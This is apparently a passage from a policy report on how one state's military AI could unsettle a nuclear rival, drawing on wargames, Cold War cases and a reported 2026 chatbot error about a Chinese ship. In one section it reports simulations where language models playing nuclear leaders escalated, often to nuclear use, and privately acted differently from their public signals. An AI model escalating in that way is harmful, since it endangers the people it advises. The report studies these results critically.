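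The restraint may not carry over to AI that finds missiles. A team whose launch orders might not get through has little reason to plan a first strike, and some players gave this as their reason for holding back. But if a rival can track a state's launchers, the state can still fire them until the attack lands, so it has more to gain by firing quickly.

The overconfidence of teams with an exploit seems more likely to carry over to AI. The briefing described exploits and vulnerabilities in almost the same words, with the same doubts about how long they would last, yet players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the neighbour's. In the serious crisis, about 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. A government with software that usually finds a rival's launchers might also trust it too much.

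The game involved 115 teams and 580 players, 71 per cent of them American, but the 21 and 11 per cent in the table represent only about six and three teams. Teams wrote their plans without an opponent to respond, so the game did not show whether a neighbour threatened in this way would back down or fire. The designers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, and they say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state builds a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. In a later article, Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised information-processing or command nodes can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation. This matters for AI because a system that combines data from many sensors may need such a node.

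### Threats backed by an automatic launch system

The mismatch is extreme when one government lets a machine decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and another doesn't. The experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that automation can strengthen a nuclear threat. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. Humans control the weapon as usual in one version, while in the other, AI will launch it automatically when Russian sensors detect the NATO missiles or aircraft.

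In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read about either an automated or an ordinary threat from Russia. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out 12.3 percentage points higher on average. They were also more reluctant to cross Vladimir Putin's red line, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

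A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, used a milder text that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable, but it had no statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the increase in belief among the public at more than 13 percentage points.

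In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read the ordinary and automated versions of the threat in random order. Automation reduced their support for crossing the red line by about nine percentage points (ten or eleven MPs), but hardly changed how likely they thought Russia was to fire. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft, reports average estimates of 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. For a vaguer threat that never mentioned nuclear weapons, the estimate was 34.3 per cent, so naming the weapons changed MPs' estimates more than automating them did.

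Oddly, MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a machine, or that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

These results don't show how a country would change its own nuclear plans in response to a rival's automation. The questionnaires asked whether Britain should help to defend Estonia, not whether it should raise its alert level or delegate launch authority. They did ask the public about military spending and nuclear disarmament, but automation made no significant difference to either. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed Russia's orders, which removed the doubt a real government would have. A state would find it hard to prove that its automated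 system was switched on, since it would not want to reveal the code, and it might bluff to get the benefit without the danger.

### When AI makes the decisions

In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a study from George Mason University's National Security Institute, people playing China faced two versions of the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan, one led by people and one by AI. The human council decided that Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu could not be defended, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it would consider an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The AI council was more cautious. The China players invaded Taiwan when they faced the AI council but backed down against the human one.

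So restraint by an AI can also lead to war if the other side sees it as weakness. But each council produced only one result, so the difference may be due to chance or to the choices of the people playing China. The AI also led the council, whereas a real president could ignore its advice.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reviews some of the work by other researchers that has found language models too aggressive. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In a comparison with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed easily with the scenario's wording.

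Payne studied how models behave over many turns, when each can build a reputation and learn from the other's behaviour. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. One superpower had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only that model was told about the accident, so it faced the problem of convincing its opponent that an apparent attack was a mistake.

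The models often escalated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the study's most widely reported figure, that the models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. Conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible.

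Deadlines made a large difference to how often the models won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. It had seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose by the deadline. Each rate comes from eight games or fewer, but the results suggest that officials who test an AI adviser in an exercise with no deadline may not learn how it would behave in a crisis with an ultimatum.

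Both sides in Payne's games were language models, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when only one side uses AI. They are also limited evidence about AI advice, because a model playing a leader in a game with a winner has a reason to escalate that an adviser might not have, and a human leader can reject an adviser's recommendation. Still, the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices, and fluent reasons for escalating could influence a tired official, especially one prone to automation bias.

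The results also depend heavily on a simulation's rules. Every game in Payne's study had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Models in those simulations tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, and their use was usually limited. The author had reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

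War on the Rocks praises Payne's design but criticises commentators who treat the results as proof that military adoption of AI will necessarily create new ways for conflicts to escalate. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experiments on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Researchers could, for example, give the same human team a cautious AI adviser in some games and an aggressive one in others, and compare the team's decisions.

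### What a direct test would require

None of these studies tests one-sided integration directly, because no player had to respond to a rival that had just gained AI able to find the player's missiles. A direct test could give some teams a rival without such AI and others a rival whose AI works well, works badly or is of unknown quality. Each team would choose among riding out an attack, launching on warning, dispersing its launchers and delegating authority. A second team would play the rival and see only what satellites and spies could plausibly reveal. The organisers could learn whether doubt about the rival's AI is enough to change a team's plans, and whether the rival understands why the plans changed.

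Such a test would have to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of teams would adopt launch on warning against a rival without the AI, and 40 per cent against a rival with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the organisers would need about 80 teams in each group. With four groups and five people to a team, they would need more than 1,600 players, not counting those who play the rival. That is nearly three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years.

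Even then, the players would make decisions in an afternoon that take governments years. They could adopt launch on warning by ticking a box, without building radars, overcoming a reluctant general staff or living with the risk of a false alarm. Few of them would be Russian or Chinese officials, whose reactions matter most to the argument.

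## When has one side's new technology unsettled a nuclear rival?

Unlike in wargames, real officials acted in the historical cases with their own countries at stake, but much of the record is still secret and historians disagree about the rest. Most of these cases also predate modern AI. A missile, a bomber or an interceptor unsettled the rival, sometimes supported by a computer.

### How the KGB scored Soviet weakness

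In December 1979, NATO announced that it would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, partly in answer to new Soviet mobile missiles aimed at the region. The Pershing II was accurate enough to threaten command bunkers and would reach its target within about ten minutes. NATO gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, which put Moscow just out of reach from West Germany, but Soviet officials doubted that figure.

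The KGB, the Soviet security service, was by then using a computer model to judge the risk of an American attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government declassified in 2015. The model held some 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet experts thought the country would be safe at 60 percent, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. These figures come from American intelligence, not from Soviet files, and nobody outside Russia knows how much weight the leadership gave them.

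The model used Soviet weakness as a measure of danger. If the score had depended only on economic output, and the American economy had grown by 3 per cent a year while the Soviet economy did not grow, the score would have fallen from 60 to 45 in ten years, even if the United States had made no preparations for war.

The KGB also began a worldwide search for more direct evidence in May 1981, when its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The search was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that headquarters had asked for alarming signs, so his colleagues reported them without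 believing them.

A search like this can easily produce its own confirmation. Suppose that in each of three capitals, a ministry's lights stay on late one night in ten for ordinary reasons. The chance of all three being lit late on a given night is one in 1,000, so that would deserve attention. But if officers in each capital report any late night during a week, each will have something to report in about half of all weeks, and headquarters will receive matching reports from all three in about one week in seven.

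### Able Archer, November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, shortly before the first Pershing IIs became operational, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which officers at headquarters practised requesting and ordering nuclear strikes on an invading army. NATO ran such exercises every year, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact routinely listened in. This time NATO used new message formats and moved its imaginary forces through every stage of alert.

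The advisory board found that the Soviet military reacted unusually. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights in Central Europe for a week, apparently to keep aircraft ready for combat. It also placed nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw some of this activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The board thought this decision fortunate but poorly informed. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

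American intelligence had come to nearly the opposite view in May 1984, concluding in a special estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Several historians agree with the estimate. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Eastern intelligence services understood that Able Archer was an exercise, and that the KGB was still setting up RYaN at the time. East German files give the second point some support, since the KGB's catalogue of 292 warning signs dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise. Mark Kramer, a historian at Harvard, has found no trace of a war scare in the records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. But Nate Jones (2016), who collected many of the declassified documents in *Able Archer 83*, thinks the danger was real.

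The evidence that the Soviet military went on alert is much stronger than the evidence that the Politburo was frightened. The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different people, since an air force commander can prepare for the worst while the leaders in Moscow expect nothing to happen. That situation would still have been dangerous, because if Perroots had recommended an American alert, Soviet commanders would have had real American preparations to report.

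The case only partly fits the argument about one-sided adoption. NATO's new missiles made Soviet officials more afraid of a surprise attack, even before any were operational. But Andropov's suspicions also had older causes, including the German invasion of 1941, which had caught the Soviet Union unprepared.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet Oko satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine-related error that nearly triggered nuclear war. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as the flames of rocket engines.

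This false alarm was a satellite malfunction, not the result of a mismatch between rivals. Clouds triggered it, not a new American system, and they would have done so even if American forces had not changed for a decade.

However, a mismatch can make a malfunction more dangerous by making a false alarm easier to believe. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm one night in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. An officer who puts the chance of an attack on any given night at one in a million should raise that to about one in 1,000 after an alarm. An officer who has heard for two years that an attack is coming, and puts the nightly chance at one in 1,000, should raise it to about 50 per cent. Petrov was looking at the satellites' reports in a year when the KGB was telling its own people to expect an attack.

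It is uncertain how close this came to war. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no single system could have led to a launch, because the leadership would have needed confirmation from other sources, including ground radars. Those radars would have shown no missiles, but they could not have detected an American attack until roughly 15 minutes before impact. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have waited several minutes without knowing whether it was real.

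### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that they would die before they could order retaliation. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders and their command posts. The press reported on the directive within weeks.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to this fear. The system could pass launch authority to surviving officers if the General Staff stopped responding. Its timing suggests that no single American weapon prompted it. Soviet engineers began work on its command rockets in 1974, five years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II, and the system entered service in 1985. American missiles grew more accurate throughout that period, and American submarines could already fire from close to the Soviet coast.

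Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made the world safer. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was true, somebody would retaliate even if Moscow had been destroyed. In terms of Schelling's game, Perimeter reduced the loss from waiting, so leaders would need to be more certain of an attack before they struck first.

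Perimeter could only have had that effect on the Soviet side, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, first described it to a wide audience in 1993. An American planner in 1985 who thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had no reason to doubt it. A Soviet government that wanted to deter such an attack should have announced the system, although doing so would also have shown the Americans what to sabotage.

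There is no public evidence that Perimeter ever came close to ordering a launch. The disagreements about how it worked matter because Yarynich's argument depends on the human officers in the bunker. A leader can risk waiting if officers will check what has happened before they fire, but not if a machine might fire by mistake.

Horowitz argues that how a state will use AI in its nuclear forces depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate. A more confident state is less likely to accept dangerous automation. Perimeter is a good example.

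### The American hunt for mobile missiles

American missiles had become accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, so in 1985 the Soviet Union began deploying the Topol, an intercontinental missile carried on a large off-road vehicle. The United States then had to find missiles that could move.

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the late 1980s was one attempt to give B-2 bomber crews new plans during a war. American war plans had taken many months to prepare and assigned each weapon a target long before any fighting, so they were of little use against vehicles that could drive away. AI at the time consisted mostly of rules written by human experts, and it could do nothing about the shortage of satellites.

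The US Air Force publicly promoted the B-2 as a way to hunt mobile missiles, so Soviet officials could learn of the general idea without spies. The Soviet Union seems not to have changed course, at least in the short term. It kept building Topols, and no public evidence shows that this particular experiment influenced any Soviet decision. The Cold War ended before either side could learn whether the bombers would have found any missiles.

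The 1991 Gulf War gave some indication of how hard it is to find and destroy mobile missile launchers from the air. Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against launchers and related targets. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but the US Air Force's survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Crews already in the air saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they located the launcher well enough to attack it on only eight.

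Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence had made more progress against Soviet mobile missiles than outsiders realised. The Iraqi experience does not refute this, because the United States had spent years studying Soviet missile units and had only weeks to study Iraqi ones. But a Soviet planner could hardly have known how much progress the Americans had made.

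Geist and Lohn suggest that states may pursue such projects, despite the poor odds and the alarm they cause, because being able to target all of a rival's launchers would bring an immense advantage. If they are right, a rival will face a long series of half-successful tracking programmes and have to judge from the outside how well each one works.

### Russia's torpedo and heavy missile

In November 2015, Russian television cameras lingered on a briefing slide prepared for President Vladimir Putin that showed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone now called Poseidon. Geist and Lohn report that most Western observers considered the leak deliberate. According to the slide, the drone would have a range of up to 10,000 kilometres, dive to 1,000 metres and reach 185 kilometres an hour. It would carry an enormous nuclear warhead to the American coast, presumably after an American first strike.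 It would be out of radio contact, so it would have to avoid American defences by itself. Geist and Lohn think only recent progress in AI had made this possible.

In this case, AI was part of Russia's response. Russia was worried about American missile defences and forces that could target its launchers. It could not match them, so it looked for a way around them, which Geist and Lohn describe as a decades-old Russian habit. Putin gave the same explanation on 1 March 2018, when he presented Poseidon and the Sarmat heavy missile to parliament and said that they answered the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The missile defence that helped to justify these weapons had a few dozen interceptors and could not stop them.

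Russia's Poseidon drone is too slow for a disarming strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, which Geist and Lohn consider a plausible cruising speed, a voyage of 7,000 kilometres would take almost three days, and American forces would have fired or dispersed long before it arrived. It also gives Russian leaders less reason to launch quickly, because they could still send it after an attack on Russia. But a war could end during those three days, and the Russian government might have no way to recall the drone.

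Sarmat creates more pressure to launch early. Each missile can carry about ten warheads and sits in a silo at a known location. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, it could destroy about ten Russian warheads for every two it used. Russia can avoid that loss by launching on warning.

Neither weapon has figured in a known nuclear crisis, but they have worsened the arms race. On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon under nuclear power. Within a day, President Donald Trump said he had ordered the United States to test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. His statement did not name Poseidon, and Russia had tested a vehicle and its reactor, not a nuclear explosive.

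How far American technology caused either programme is debatable. Russia needed to replace its ageing Soviet heavy missiles anyway, particularly since cooperation with the Ukrainian company that had designed and maintained them ended after 2014. Soviet engineers had drawn up plans for a giant nuclear torpedo in the early 1950s, long before anyone had a working missile defence. Weapons designers may have used American defences to justify funding for projects they already wanted. Even so, a credible fear of those defences would have made it much easier to persuade Moscow to approve such projects.

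### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the United States and China had narrowly avoided a confrontation. The report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on anonymous sources. Ten days later, The Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, in which Biddle (2026) complained that the technology industry was preoccupied with imaginary disasters while it ignored a real one.

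In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst in US special operations asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the underlying intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.

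The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called the operation off. The account by Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that followed CNN's text closely, shows how many people vouched for each part of the story.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
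| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public, and that there is too little evidence to judge whether a boarding would have led to a clash. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is also unclear what checks anyone made before the report reached the people planning the operation. TechRadar's headline goes further than the evidence, because it refers to nuclear arms on board when the false report concerned components.

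The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not respond to CNN, and a Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and remains committed to rigorous verification. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter was based on the public accounts and added no operational details, according to Gulf News (*3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

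The AI contributed to the danger by misidentifying the cargo and then making the mistake look like finished intelligence. A raw chatbot answer might have made a reader suspicious, but a report in the usual format would suggest that an analyst had weighed the evidence. A person still chose to circulate the report, and others began planning an operation without checking the underlying data. Automation bias probably played a part, although nobody has published what the analyst thought of the chatbot's answer.

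False intelligence about a Chinese ship does not require AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. Biddle's suggestion that the 2026 incident could have led to human extinction therefore seems exaggerated, since several governments would first have had to make several more bad decisions. However, armed troops boarding a ship during a war are more likely to cause deaths than an agreed search in port, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993.

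On the available evidence, this was simply an error, and the false report misled the Americans who had produced it. One-sided integration unsettles a rival when the rival changes its plans because of what the other side has fielded, or misunderstands what the other side's systems are doing. No published account suggests that China knew about the planned boarding or changed anything in response.

If the boarding had gone ahead, the error could have led to a mismatch within hours. Chinese leaders would have seen American troops seize one of their ships over an accusation they knew to be false. Since they could not have known that a chatbot had misread a manifest, they would probably have looked for a political motive, such as a wish to humiliate China or prepare the public for a wider war. American leaders, still trusting the report, would have taken Chinese denials as lies.

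The disclosure may affect how China interprets American conduct. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of checking. In a future confrontation, an official in Beijing who remembers the incident might give the United States the benefit of the doubt, because its software may have made another mistake. The official might also decide that American intentions don't reliably predict what American forces will do.

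### What changes when the new technology is software

In the Soviet and Russian cases, the other side's technology caused alarm before it was proven to work. NATO's missiles caused alarm before they arrived, and American missile defences did so even though they could not stop a Russian attack. The responses were hard for the other side to see. Western governments learned of RYaN from a spy, and the American public learned of Perimeter after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Poseidon was an exception because Russia wanted the Americans to know about it.

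These cases are poor data for estimating how often new technology unsettles a nuclear rival. They are famous because a rival reacted or something nearly went wrong, and historians rarely write about new technology that drew no reaction. They also all ended without nuclear use, so we can't use them to learn what separates a close call from a catastrophe.

AI gives a rival less time to prepare and fewer things it can count. Almost four years passed between NATO's decision to deploy the Pershing II and the arrival of the first missiles. Both sides knew how many there would be, and inspectors watched their elimination under a treaty signed in 1987. By contrast, TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel had used the Pentagon's generative AI platform within five months. Outsiders can't tell from that figure whether people are using the software to book travel or to choose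 targets, and an organisation can start using the same program for something else overnight.

AI also produces errors that are harder to recognise. Petrov saw five missiles on his screen and knew that an attack with so few made no sense. An experienced officer can compare a crude satellite false alarm like that with what a real attack should look like. A language model's mistake may come with plausible reasons and in the expected format, as it did with the Chinese ship. A future officer in Petrov's position might receive a written assessment explaining why an enemy would launch only five missiles. Such mistakes could give leaders the false confidence that Shanahan warns of.

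## What AI are the United States, China and Russia fielding, and how do they react to each other?

By late 2026 the United States, China and Russia were all using AI in their armed forces, mostly for intelligence, planning, logistics and drones. There is much less public evidence that they use it in their nuclear forces. That is only partly reassuring, because forces outside a nuclear command can also use AI to search for a rival's launchers.

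### American systems

The most widely used American military AI is GenAI.mil, a general office tool that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

The armed forces have also used AI in war. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American specialists in military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. One of the systems was apparently Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to pick out objects in drone footage. The source for Maven's use in Iran is fairly weak. It is an opinion article in Annahar, *The rise of algorithmic war*, which mentions it while discussing a 2026 book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson.

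Nuclear uses of AI are well behind other military uses. Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on some, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has mostly described AI as something it wants. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Cotton also said that it needed data scientists and that a gap remained before the nuclear systems could adopt the technology. In August 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that AI could give intelligence analysts earlier warning of change, support leaders' decisions and run quick wargames, but that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

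Saalman lists places where AI may already have entered American nuclear forces, including maintenance of the warhead stockpile, sensor pods for the B-52 bomber and diagnostics for the terminals that connect aircrews to the command network. Most of these would have little influence on what a president sees during an attack, and a program that predicts radio failures would not find Chinese launchers.

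Strategic Command's language may worry Beijing more than its programmes do. In October 2024 Cotton said that American superiority in AI allowed "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". Both also insisted that humans would keep making the decisions. That would do little to reassure a Chinese planner who fears that conventional missiles will destroy China's nuclear forces, because a human could still order such an attack.

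### Chinese systems

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, which are among the best evidence of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The requests don't show whether suppliers delivered these systems or whether the systems worked.

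Finished products are harder to judge. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. According to The Japan Times' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), it runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle as a sign of progress in the arms race with the United States. The PLA also displayed "unmanned intelligent" units at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which confirmed that the vehicles exist but revealed very little about their software.

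The fullest recent account of the PLA's thinking is RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with ties to the PLA. Many of the articles were about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Their writers also complained of too little real-world data, especially from under the sea, and warned that AI might invent facts or make errors so unlike human ones that officers would overlook them.

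The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for things its officers often do badly, such as judging a situation or making an operational decision without help. Wang and colleagues think the PLA might turn to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. That would be worrying, because an officer who struggles to judge a situation alone is poorly equipped to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

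The evidence on Chinese nuclear forces is even thinner. Saalman connects AI with the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and with hypersonic gliders, early-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers. Most of this evidence comes from technical, media and industry reports. Some of the functions involved, such as precision guidance, can work without machine learning, so these connections may overstate how much AI China has fielded. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is also studying how AI could help its missiles get past defences.

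### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Its main finding, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), is that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could make the country's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese summary published by UDN, adds that Chinese experts worry about falling behind in the same technology. It also says the missile force closely watches US Strategic Command, which has made plain that it wants AI to improve its decisions. Remarks like Cotton's and Correll's therefore have an audience in China.

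Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears an American ability to strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. China is more exposed to this than Russia would be. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them separately from its missiles. In a crisis, crews would have to join the warheads to the missiles and drive the launchers out, and a satellite might detect any of that movement.

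La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) notes that the Times review contains no proof that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and no official statement from Beijing. The figure of 100 is the number of studies Buckley read, not the number that express the fear.

Chinese researchers and at least one senior PLA officer have raised the matter. Speaking anonymously at a security conference in Singapore in June 2024, the officer said that the United States was putting AI into its weapons as fast and as widely as possible, and asked what would happen if it did the same in nuclear systems. Focus.ua's *Китай и США боятся воевать друг с другом* relays the remark from the South China Morning Post. Xi Jinping also held a meeting on the military uses of AI in July 2026, which is good evidence that China's top leadership is paying attention to the subject, but not that it has any particular fear.

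The fear dates back to at least 2021, when an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, warned that swarms of drones could slip through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation. The article, described in a survey of Chinese writing from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, called the result "unilaterally assured destruction". Other Chinese experts had already disagreed in a 2020 journal article, which argued that drones with conventional explosives could not break hardened silos, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean would be too hard for drones to reach. Chinese specialists are thus divided over the technology much as the Americans at RAND's 2017 workshops were.

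RAND's review and the one in the Times asked different questions, so they conflict less than they first seem to. For RAND, Wang and colleagues looked at what PLA journals say about adopting AI. They found that the writers paid little attention to the risk of escalation, and list this as a possible blind spot. In the Times, Buckley looked for what military and civilian researchers say about AI and nuclear weapons. Researchers can worry a great deal about the other side's AI and hardly at all about how their own looks to that side. RAND also quotes researchers at a PLA university who warn that autonomous weapons would make an unnamed "hegemonic country" readier to use force abroad.

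If that reading is right, mutual adjustment is less likely, because Chinese officers who expect their own faster kill chains to be harmless may not see why Americans would respond to them.

### The 90-second claim

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute, wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This was the most widely repeated detail in the Times review. Clubic rightly describes it as a scenario rather than a demonstrated capability.

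The longer figure is roughly the time a president might have between a warning and the arrival of enemy missiles. Software could shorten the work of confirming the attack and preparing options, but it can't make a president think faster. The president could finish in 90 seconds only by accepting the software's first suggestion almost at once or by having approved the response in advance.

The effect of a faster decision also depends on what the United States is deciding. If it were retaliating, deciding faster would do little harm to China's launchers, because China would already have fired. If it were planning a surprise attack, it could choose the moment and take weeks to decide. Deciding in ninety seconds would help it most in a crisis, when Chinese launchers were already moving and each sighting would soon be out of date. With a missile that flies for 30 minutes, the faster decision would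 shrink the area where a launcher could be to between a quarter and a half of its former size. Brown's account of Chinese fears fits a crisis best.

The 90-second figure could cause trouble even if it is wrong. Analysts who study Chinese procedures describe six stages between everyday readiness and a launch, according to Kristensen and colleagues. At the fourth, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch once they receive a formal order from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. That order is the sixth stage. Chinese leaders who believed that Washington could act in 90 seconds might doubt that they would have time to complete all six. They could then keep more units at a high stage in peacetime, which would leave fewer steps at which somebody could catch a mistake.

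### How much such writing reveals

Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of Chinese strategy, gives two reasons in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* why outsiders can read some of the secretive PLA's studies. An army has to teach its own officers, and until about ten years ago anyone could buy some of the PLA's teaching books in certain Chinese bookshops. A state that wants to deter its enemies also has to tell them something about its weapons. But Cunningham says open sources cannot reveal China's actual war plans, or what its leaders were thinking when they made a choice.

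Journal articles are some way removed from either. Researchers may write them to win funding, please a superior or show that they have read the foreign literature. Wang and colleagues caution that academic research may not match what the PLA does in practice, and the Jamestown Foundation survey acknowledges its "limited predictive power".

Chinese analyses such as the 2018 Tsinghua University report draw on American studies, and American analysts then cite the Chinese analyses as proof of what China fears, so a reader may count the same idea twice as evidence.

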